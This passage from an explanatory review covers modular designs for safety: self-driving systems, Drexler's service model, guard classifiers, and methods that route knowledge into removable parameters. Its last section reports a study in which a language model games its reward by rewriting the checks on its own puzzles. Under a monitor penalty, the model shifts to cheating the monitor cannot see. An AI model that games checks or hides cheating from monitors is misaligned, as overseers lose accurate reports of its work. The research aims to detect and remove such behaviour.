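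The calculation leaves out information lost between stages. Suppose the perception model assigns a 30% chance that a shape beside the road is a child. If the interface allows only "child" or "no child", the model outputs the more likely answer, "no child", and the planner doesn't slow the car. Both stages have worked as designed. An engineer could add the probability to the interface, but some other detail would still be missing, such as which way the child is facing. End-to-end training adjusts the perception model to reduce errors in the final driving decision, so nobody has to list these details in advance.

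Errors add up when each stage depends on the one before, but a separate check on the finished plan reduces failures. A checker that caught 90% of bad plans would cut failures from 59 to about 6 in 1,000. It would need its own view of the road, because a checker relying on the same list of objects would miss the same child.

Speech recognition and translation both started as pipelines. A speech recogniser of the 2000s had an acoustic model that turned a recording into likely speech sounds, a dictionary that turned those into words, and a language model that picked the most plausible sentence. Researchers began to replace all three with single networks in about 2014, and Google put one on its phones in 2019. Google's translation service, which had pieced together translated phrases, switched to a single neural network in 2016. Google reported that the new system made an average of 60% fewer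 errors than the old one on simple sentences.

In both fields, developers had huge collections of correct final answers to train on, and users could tolerate an occasional mistake. Developers of self-driving cars can also collect examples of good driving, but one mistake can kill someone.

### Tesla and Wayve: one network

In 1989 a small end-to-end network called ALVINN, with 29 hidden units, steered a vehicle directly from camera and laser images, but pipelines dominated for more than two decades afterward. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) attributes the recent shift toward end-to-end driving to the "long tail" of rare situations, which are too varied for engineers to write rules for, and to the driving data that large fleets now collect. Developers usually train a network first to imitate good human drivers, then use reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous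 cases, many of them simulated.

Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with one network in 2024. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, gave the reasons in a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He said the interfaces in a modular system are "leaky abstractions" because they can't carry all the detail and uncertainty in the camera images. In one of his examples, a car must either drive through a puddle or move into the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether another car is coming and whether the view is clear enough to tell. In another, a modular pipeline might need a detector for chicken legs, because chickens are crossing the road and the car has to judge from small movements whether the last one intends to follow.

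The difficulty with a single network is the amount of input it must process. Elluswamy estimates that eight cameras and 30 seconds of history come to about two billion tokens, which the network must reduce to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The network can easily learn to brake for the wrong reason. Tesla's main remedy is to train on unusual events, which it selects from the roughly 500 years of driving its fleet could record each day.

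Tesla's engineers still inspect the driving network by attaching extra outputs to it, including a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. They use these outputs in training and debugging, and can detach them in the car to save time. For testing, Tesla trained a separate network to simulate what the cameras would see after each action. The simulator can use information that the driving network never receives, so engineers can verify the two independently. Tesla therefore does use separately trained models, one for driving and another for testing.

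Wayve, a London company that sells driving software to carmakers, also trains a single network. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone won't remove dangerous errors and that the architecture must be "safe by design". But he argues that adding a rule-based system to a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds", or at least extra cost and complexity. His argument is partly commercial, because Wayve wants to spread the cost of one model over many carmakers, cities and types of vehicle.

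In a July 2026 report for Reuters, Shirouzu writes that Wayve's system produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths through it. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its programmers did not foresee. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, called the system the most advanced but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

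### Waymo: a few large parts and a separate check

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, started with many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company now favours fewer, larger models, for the same reasons Sutton gave for preferring general methods.

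Its current design has three main parts, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and reacts quickly.
2. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane may be physically clear, but this model can signal that the car should take another route.
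3. A decoder receives the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates possible paths for the car.

The parts exchange learned vectors, and Waymo trains them end-to-end, so training adjusts all three to reduce errors in the final path. They also produce human-readable outputs, including a list of objects and a layout of the road. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how a developer trains a system and doesn't rule out modules.

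This arrangement avoids much of the information loss, but it makes the readable outputs less reliable as an explanation, because the decoder also receives vectors. The object list can be correct while the decoder relies on something else. Similarly, *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) notes that planning in research systems does not depend equally on the outputs of all the earlier modules, even when they train together. Subramanian and colleagues found a related problem in module networks, whose "find" modules did work that their names didn't suggest.

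Readable outputs still help with checking, because engineers can compare the object list with what was really on the road. Waymo also runs a separate validation layer in the car, which tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. The layer can test a path without information about why the decoder produced it, but it needs an accurate description of the road and uses AI itself, so it can't mathematically guarantee safety.

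Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has not published the comparison, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour it because of its long head start.

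### Mobileye: rules that nobody has to learn

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has kept more of the traditional division. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, which Mobileye develops and refines independently. The company also combines several kinds of sensors and algorithms so that one can compensate when another fails.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), two of Mobileye's leaders, give a statistical argument for training the parts of a driving system separately. In *Autonomous decisions*, they accept that a fixed description of the road limits what a planner can respond to, but argue that each part needs far less training data than one network that must learn everything from video. Boopathy and colleagues' theory of modular networks involves a similar tradeoff.

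Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz show how hard it is to rely on data alone by imagining a system that fails once in a million hours and needs to fail only once in ten million. Its failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour of driving. If a million cars each drive an hour a day, they meet about one of these situations daily. To reach the target, engineers have to fix 900 of them, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take around three years, even if every fix works and causes no new problem. The wait would actually be closer to six years, because the cars meet unfixed situations less often as more are fixed.

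The example shows why rare failures are hard to eliminate, but it doesn't compare architectures. A separate perception model also has to learn about unusual vehicles and odd road layouts. Mobileye can use less data only where a rule or a smaller task covers the case.

Its best-known rules are called RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety). One gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

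Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car may brake as hard as c. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car could cover 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 = 65.4 metres before stopping. The front car could stop in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40 metres. The formula gives this distance, so no network has to learn it from crashes. But the formula can't help if the perception system misses the front car or misjudges its speed.

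Mobileye has added a vision-language model for complicated scenes but keeps it out of safety-critical control. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the model guides the planner on what a scene means and does not steer. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane. The fast system avoids hitting the officer, while the slower vision-language model recognises an instruction to wait or change course. The slower model can be late or wrong without directly causing a collision, provided the fast system works.

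### How far apart the designs are

| Company | Driving system | Outputs people can inspect | Checks on the driving | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Two encoders and a decoder, trained end-to-end | Objects and road layout | Separate validation layer in the car | Driverless taxis |
| Tesla | One network | 3D scene and explanations in words | Human supervision in customers' cars | Driver assistance, and driverless taxis in Austin |
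| Wayve | One network with a safety subsystem | Safety map | Safe paths from the map, and safety drivers in its London taxis | Taxi trials, and deals to supply carmakers |
| Mobileye | Separate models for sensing, planning and acting | Description of the road and its users | RSS rules and redundant sensing | Driver assistance, with driverless taxis planned |

The labels "modular" and "end-to-end" exaggerate the differences. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its single network, and suspected that Wayve and Tesla play down their modularity for marketing reasons. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz had pointed out that a single network with an extra output for objects is still end-to-end, and that this output helps it learn. For example, a network may encounter many tractors beside the road before one blocks its path, and learning to recognise them there prepares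 it for that case.

Other companies also put checks around learned planners. GM's *Compound AI* describes end-to-end training combined with constraints, basic physics and traffic rules. At a Tokyo summit in September 2026, Nvidia presented a system in which a traditional planner and a reasoning model each propose a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

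The safety records don't show which division is best. Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars had serious-injury crashes less than a tenth as often as human drivers. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that Waymo ran without drivers in 14 American cities by September 2026, while Wayve's new London taxis carried safety drivers. But Waymo also has lidar, detailed maps and many more years of driverless operation. Elluswamy says that Teslas in self-driving mode go at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven ones, but people supervised most of those miles, so the figure measures the car and the person together.

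Carmakers are adopting the end-to-end approach first in cars whose driver remains responsible. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's software in its cars within two years. The companies called the system driving assistance and did not specify a level of automation (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). With driving assistance, the human driver provides the independent check that Waymo had to build.

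### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Some researchers hoped that advanced AI as a whole would consist of separate, limited systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against the common picture of a superintelligent AI as a single agent with its own goals. He expected Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a growing collection of systems that each deliver a particular result. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Translating a book is such a task, even if the system translates better than any human and needs a detailed understanding of the world.

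In this model, the collection of services as a whole has general intelligence, because some of the services develop new ones. If someone needs a system for designing bridges, existing services can gather the data, train a model and test it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of Drexler's report, Shah (2019) explains that automated AI research could then lead to an intelligence explosion without a general agent. People could still build agents, but as one kind of product among many.

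The safety argument for these systems resembles the one for a pipeline. People can inspect what passes between services and test each service against its task. One service can check another. A translation service doesn't need to plan beyond the translation. Nobody has to give one system all the knowledge, goals and access that would let it act on its own.

Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services might be easier to control, but worried that people could misuse them and that somebody might build a dangerous agent anyway. Others argued that the market would demand agents, because customers who want to make money would prefer a system that can pursue that aim with little supervision to services they have to combine themselves. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that agents would also be more capable, because they can choose which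 information to collect and which calculations to run.

Many readers took Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model for each task. The most important later criticism was that this would often waste money, because developers could train one foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many uses. By 2023 it was clear that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

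Drexler's definition of a service allows this, since a general model that translates one document and stops has still performed a bounded task. But the safety argument becomes weaker, because a translation service that runs on a general model has all of that model's skills, including those not needed for translation. Keeping the service to its task then depends on instructions and permissions instead of on what the model has learned.

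### Tools, teams and routers

Current systems have many separate components, but a general model usually directs them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of asking ChatGPT for 3,456 × 3,678. The language model writes a short Python program, a computer runs it, and the model puts the result, 12,711,168, into a sentence. The programs that call ready-made vision models work much the same way.

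Such a tool is an excellent module because its interface is readable, engineers can test it alone, and many models can use it. But adding a calculator doesn't remove anything from the language model, which still decides when to use it and what to do with the answer. Tools therefore let a general agent do more, whereas Drexler had hoped that services would make such an agent unnecessary. A developer can limit the agent by withholding a tool, such as access to a bank account, but this only prevents actions that require that tool.

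Teams of agents look even more like a collection of services. In a research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent split a question into parts and gave each part to another agent, which searched the web and reported back. The lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the others were Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same family. The team scored 90% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test, but such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

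In many teams, all the agents are copies of one model. Their roles come from their instructions, so a "reviewer" and a "programmer" may have identical parameters. Splitting the work lets the agents read more material in parallel, but it provides less independent checking than the separate names suggest. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1% of faults. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spots, all three may miss close to 10%.

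A product router chooses between whole models, much as the router in a mixture chooses between experts. OpenAI launched one with GPT-5 in August 2025. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* explains that the router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the question, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour.

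Many users disliked the result. Fortune (2025) reported complaints about uneven answers, and OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied such routers, suspected but could not confirm that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription, and made the fast model their default. Most people had been unwilling to wait for slower answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% and had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

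In March 2026, OpenAI still offered automatic routing to enterprise customers. By August, paying users had a slider for how much thought the model puts into an answer, and free users had a "Think" button, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Users now do part of the routing themselves, much as an app or a customer account selects an adapter.

### Guard models

Guard models are the clearest surviving example of the separation that Drexler hoped for. A guard model is a classifier that checks a language model's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks material it classifies as dangerous. The guard only has to be good at this task, and the main model can have any architecture.

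Anthropic calls its version a constitutional classifier. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for requests and another for replies. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute. The improved version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

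*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares that design with three later ones. The first uses a single classifier that reads each exchange as a whole, so it can judge a reply in context. This took more compute, so the researchers then split the screening into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can save. Suppose the first stage adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model, and the second would add 25% if it read everything. If the first stage passes on 5% of exchanges, the total is

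0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35%

In the version Anthropic put into production, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

| Version | Added compute | Effect on ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Refusal rate up by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations |
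| Probe followed by a stronger classifier, 2026 | About 1% | Refusal rate of 0.05% in the first week of use |

These rates would produce about 3,800 and 500 refusals per million conversations. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers measured the rates on different traffic. Still, both drawbacks shrank sharply within a year, and the production system also did best of the four when people tried to defeat it.

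The change that produced these savings also made the guard less separate from the main model. A classifier that reads only text can protect any language model, and its developer can test it without the main model. A probe, however, works only with the model whose activity it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe. Waymo made a similar choice when it let the parts of its driving system exchange vectors as well as lists of objects.

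Guards otherwise pass the removal test easily, because switching one off leaves the main model unchanged. This also means that a guard removes no knowledge from the model and protects only the services where an operator runs it.

Several large developers use guards. Anthropic has run classifiers for material related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological risks the same year. A fast classifier finds relevant conversations, and a reasoning model then examines them. Meta has published guard models called Llama Guard since 2023, so smaller companies can add screening without training their own guards.

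### Scientist AI

A classifier judges text, but an agent can also cause harm through actions whose consequences are hard to foresee. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as a guardrail against such harm. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

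Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was above a threshold. It would weigh the theories by how well the data support them:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm, if the theory is true)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance that an action will cause harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 50% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509, or about 5.1%. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would allow it, because the risk under that theory is 0.1%.

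The 2025 paper is a proposal, with no overhead or refusal rate to compare with those of the classifiers. Both would probably be higher for Scientist AI. A classifier can recognise forbidden material with much less ability than the model it guards, but Scientist AI would have to predict the effects of plans made by a very capable agent. A guardrail much weaker than the agent might miss a harm or, if it accounted for its own uncertainty, block many useful actions. Developers could reduce the overhead by building the guardrail from the same base model as the agent, but the two might then make the same mistakes.

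## Safety by confining capabilities and behaviours to removable parameters

A guard model can block a dangerous answer, but the knowledge behind that answer stays in the main model. Data filtering prevents the model from learning unwanted material by leaving it out of the training data. But a developer who wants one model for the public and another for virologists has to train twice, and also has to find the unwanted material in an enormous collection of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents. Only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

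Some researchers have therefore let a model train on everything while directing the unwanted knowledge into parameters that they can later delete.

### Gradient routing

The method that Cloud and colleagues introduced, gradient routing, changes how a network learns without changing how it computes an answer. Each training example passes forward through the whole network as usual. When the corrections flow back, a mask chosen from the example's label determines which parameters they reach. If a layer's output is a, and the mask m is 1 where learning is allowed and 0 where it isn't, the layer passes on

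m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function "stop" leaves a number unchanged but blocks gradients from passing back through it. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't change the network's predictions.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. Expand: add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train on all the data, but in those layers let the labelled text change mainly the extra neurons.
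3. Ablate: delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

The labels determine which parameters learn from which text, so the network has no router to train and avoids the problem that made many earlier modular designs fail.

The first language test used a model with 28 million parameters and simple children's stories. Cloud and colleagues treated every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland as unwanted, a fifth of the data. When all these stories had labels, data filtering was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

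### Absorption

Routing can beat filtering even when both rely on the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the removable neurons. Those neurons are also active on similar unlabelled examples, where they reduce the error, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same features.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Its answer on forest stories is r + f, where r is an ordinary parameter and f a removable one. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. Half of the examples are labelled and change only f, while the rest are unlabelled and change r and f equally. If training alternates between the two kinds in small steps, f grows twice as fast as r, and learning stops when r is 1/3 and f is 2/3. Deleting f then leaves a third of the answer. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead,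 an ordinary model would still learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones.

The example assumes that f is equally useful on labelled and unlabelled stories, which may not hold in a real network. It also requires f to take part in predictions on the unlabelled stories. DEMix uses only the expert for each document's own domain, so unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, and deleting the forest expert achieved nothing unless every label was present.

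Absorption can extend beyond the labelled words. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

The researchers also tried to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", but the result was less clean. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training and retrained it on two biology examples. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement hardly changed this, which suggests that the model had lost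 more than the ability to predict those words. But 0.18 is a small increase, and the model may still know a lot of virology.

In an online discussion of the paper, Cloud and colleagues agreed that their routing method "hurts performance a lot" in the test with children's stories. They added that masking parameters instead of layer outputs worked much better.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed that idea into selective gradient masking. Their method sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block as removable, and treats text in three ways:

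| Text | Making a prediction | Learning from the error | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole model runs | Gradients for the ordinary parameters are set to zero | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | The whole model runs | As usual | Both |
| Labelled as ordinary | The removable parameters are set to zero | As usual | Ordinary only |

The last row trains the model to work without its removable part, so that deleting the part later does less damage.

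The main improvement, shown in the first row, is that selective gradient masking calculates every gradient normally and then discards those that belong to ordinary parameters. Cloud and colleagues instead blocked the gradient at a layer's output, which also cut off the corrections that earlier layers needed and still let unwanted text change the second half of each MLP.

In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part of each block was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They compared this model with models trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

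The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% to 6% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models were better at general knowledge than the unfiltered one. All the models ran for the same number of training steps, so the filtered ones trained on more general text in place of biology. Masking instead slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

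The earlier form of gradient routing would have needed roughly five times the compute to match a weakly filtered model, because by the end of training it had only reached the level that model reached a fifth of the way through.

Masking removes more biology knowledge than filtering does for any given level of other knowledge retained, as Shilov and colleagues emphasise, but the weak filter had already removed most of it with much less damage to medicine and chemistry. Whether removing a little more justifies the extra damage depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is. The researchers expect filters to do worse with larger models, which may learn a lot from the few documents that a filter misses.

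Retraining tests whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on half biology text and half other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The comparison included RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activations on the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
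| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery after masking took about two-thirds as much biology text as the model had first trained on. The masked model might have resisted retraining partly because it was worse all round. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, masking did about as well as the weak filter. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at the start of retraining, so some of the knowledge was probably only hidden.

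A second test measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the ordinary parameters. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the parameters meant to hold the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Filtering out only the labelled Spanish before training would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens for the model to learn from. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

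Spanish is an easy case, however. Armstrong and colleagues found that languages, unlike academic subjects, already separate cleanly inside ordinary models. The biology test is therefore the better guide to removing knowledge of weapons.

The same bilingual model provided the most direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues gave it Spanish text with the masks off and measured how strongly each group of parameters would change. The text would mainly have changed the removable parameters, although nothing forced it to. But the ordinary parameters would have changed almost as much on Spanish text as on English, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

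In principle, a single training run could produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The settings used in the Wikipedia test weren't suitable for this, because the model was poor at biology even before the deletion. An unfiltered model could have matched its biology performance with 85% less compute. With looser masking, that figure was 30% before the deletion and still 88% after it.

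### GRAM: one module for each restricted subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea to several subjects at once by giving each one a module that the developer can switch on or off. In this method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), each layer computes

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large core MLP, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the matching E is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. The layer resembles a mixture of experts, except that labels decide which modules train on which text.

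Two kinds of training batch follow different rules:

- On text from a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module both run. The module always learns from the batch, while the rest of the model learns from it with probability p.
- On general text, the core runs and learns. With probability q, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that the second rule keeps the model good at general text whichever modules are on later. In a small test without this rule, general performance fell whenever a module was switched on.

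The first rule lets the core learn from some restricted text, which improves the core and gives the modules a better base to build on. In the main experiment p was 0.5, so the core learned from half of the virology batches. In a small test, raising p from 0 to 1 improved general performance but left much more knowledge of the restricted subjects in the core.

The researchers measure performance with a compute ratio. Suppose they train an ordinary model on all the data for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that GRAM predicts as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

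A model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from its general knowledge of English, so a ratio well above zero doesn't necessarily mean that removal has failed. It is more useful to compare the ratio with that of a filtered model, as in this test on a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four topics restricted. The last column gives the ratio after the researchers retrained each model on a small sample of the removed topics.

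| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering, one model per profile | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt lost nearly all its effect after retraining. DEMix did badly at everything because its experts had no shared core, so each had to learn basic English from its own small part of the data.

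The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model. Its general training data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects, each with only about 40 million tokens, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for a company's private code, the programming language Lisp. The researchers compared five profiles, one with no restricted subject and four with one each.

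GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and it needed one training run instead of five. It also resisted retraining much better than MaxEnt, but each retraining sample had only about half a million tokens. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore a removed subject, even in a filtered model.

Ordinary LoRA adapters, trained on top of a model that had seen only general text, did about as well as GRAM in this test, but they did worse when several were on at once. With all four on, their performance fell in every category, whereas GRAM with all its modules on kept its performance on virology. Combining modules matters because four modules that can be switched on in any combination give 16 profiles from one training run. The researchers don't know why GRAM combines better. The modules' architecture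 doesn't seem to be the reason, since another experiment found little difference between GRAM modules built as small MLPs and as LoRA adapters.

The researchers then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell, both with filtering and with GRAM. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help on every subject, while larger ones learn more facts specific to virology or nuclear physics, which general text can't supply. This is encouraging for both methods, but the researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was also unexpectedly good at virology with the module on, probably because they had changed how they combined gradients and hadn't adjusted another setting to match.

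GRAM's clearest advantage appeared in a model with 400 million parameters, when the researchers hid half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained the core and all the modules on it together.

| Method, with half the labels missing | Removed subjects (lower is better) | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 | not reported |
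| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but didn't test this directly. They also switched to much smaller modules for this experiment and hid labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as a dangerous protocol buried in a dull paper. If those documents resemble nothing in the labelled set, the modules may not absorb them.

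### GRAFT: a removable part for cheating

A developer may also want to remove a behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in reinforcement learning without doing the task. Models often find ways to do this because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. The developer can penalise the reward hacking that a monitor catches, but the model may then learn the kinds that the monitor misses.

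Cloud and colleagues had tried gradient routing for this problem on a 25-square grid where an agent should go to diamonds and avoid ghosts. The training procedure only sometimes received information about which one the agent had reached. Routing did much better than the alternatives in the paper, but an independent analysis later found that stopping ordinary training early worked about as well.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two small adapters, one to keep and one to discard. Training then works as follows:

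1. The model attempts a task with both adapters on, and receives the usual reward.
2. If the monitor sees nothing wrong, both adapters learn from the attempt.
3. If the monitor flags the attempt, only the adapter to discard learns from it, at double strength.
4. In between, the model practises with only the adapter to keep, on tasks where cheating is impossible or carries a penalty.
5. After training, the developer deletes the other adapter.

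The monitor never changes the reward in the main tasks, so a model gains nothing there by hiding its cheating. The double strength in the third step serves the same purpose. Without it, flagged behaviour would be reinforced half as strongly as the rest, because only one adapter is learning, and this would act as a mild penalty.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model has to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It writes both a solution and the program that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the check. It can therefore cheat by writing a check that accepts anything, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case where the check accepted anything, but no cases of the other two kinds of cheating.

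With a penalty, the model stopped writing checks that accept anything. Instead, it removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of its attempts. The monitor detected none of this, so a developer might have concluded that the model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of attempts, always in the way that the monitor could detect. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second adapter, the rate fell to 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Without routing, when both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one left a cheating rate of about 22%.

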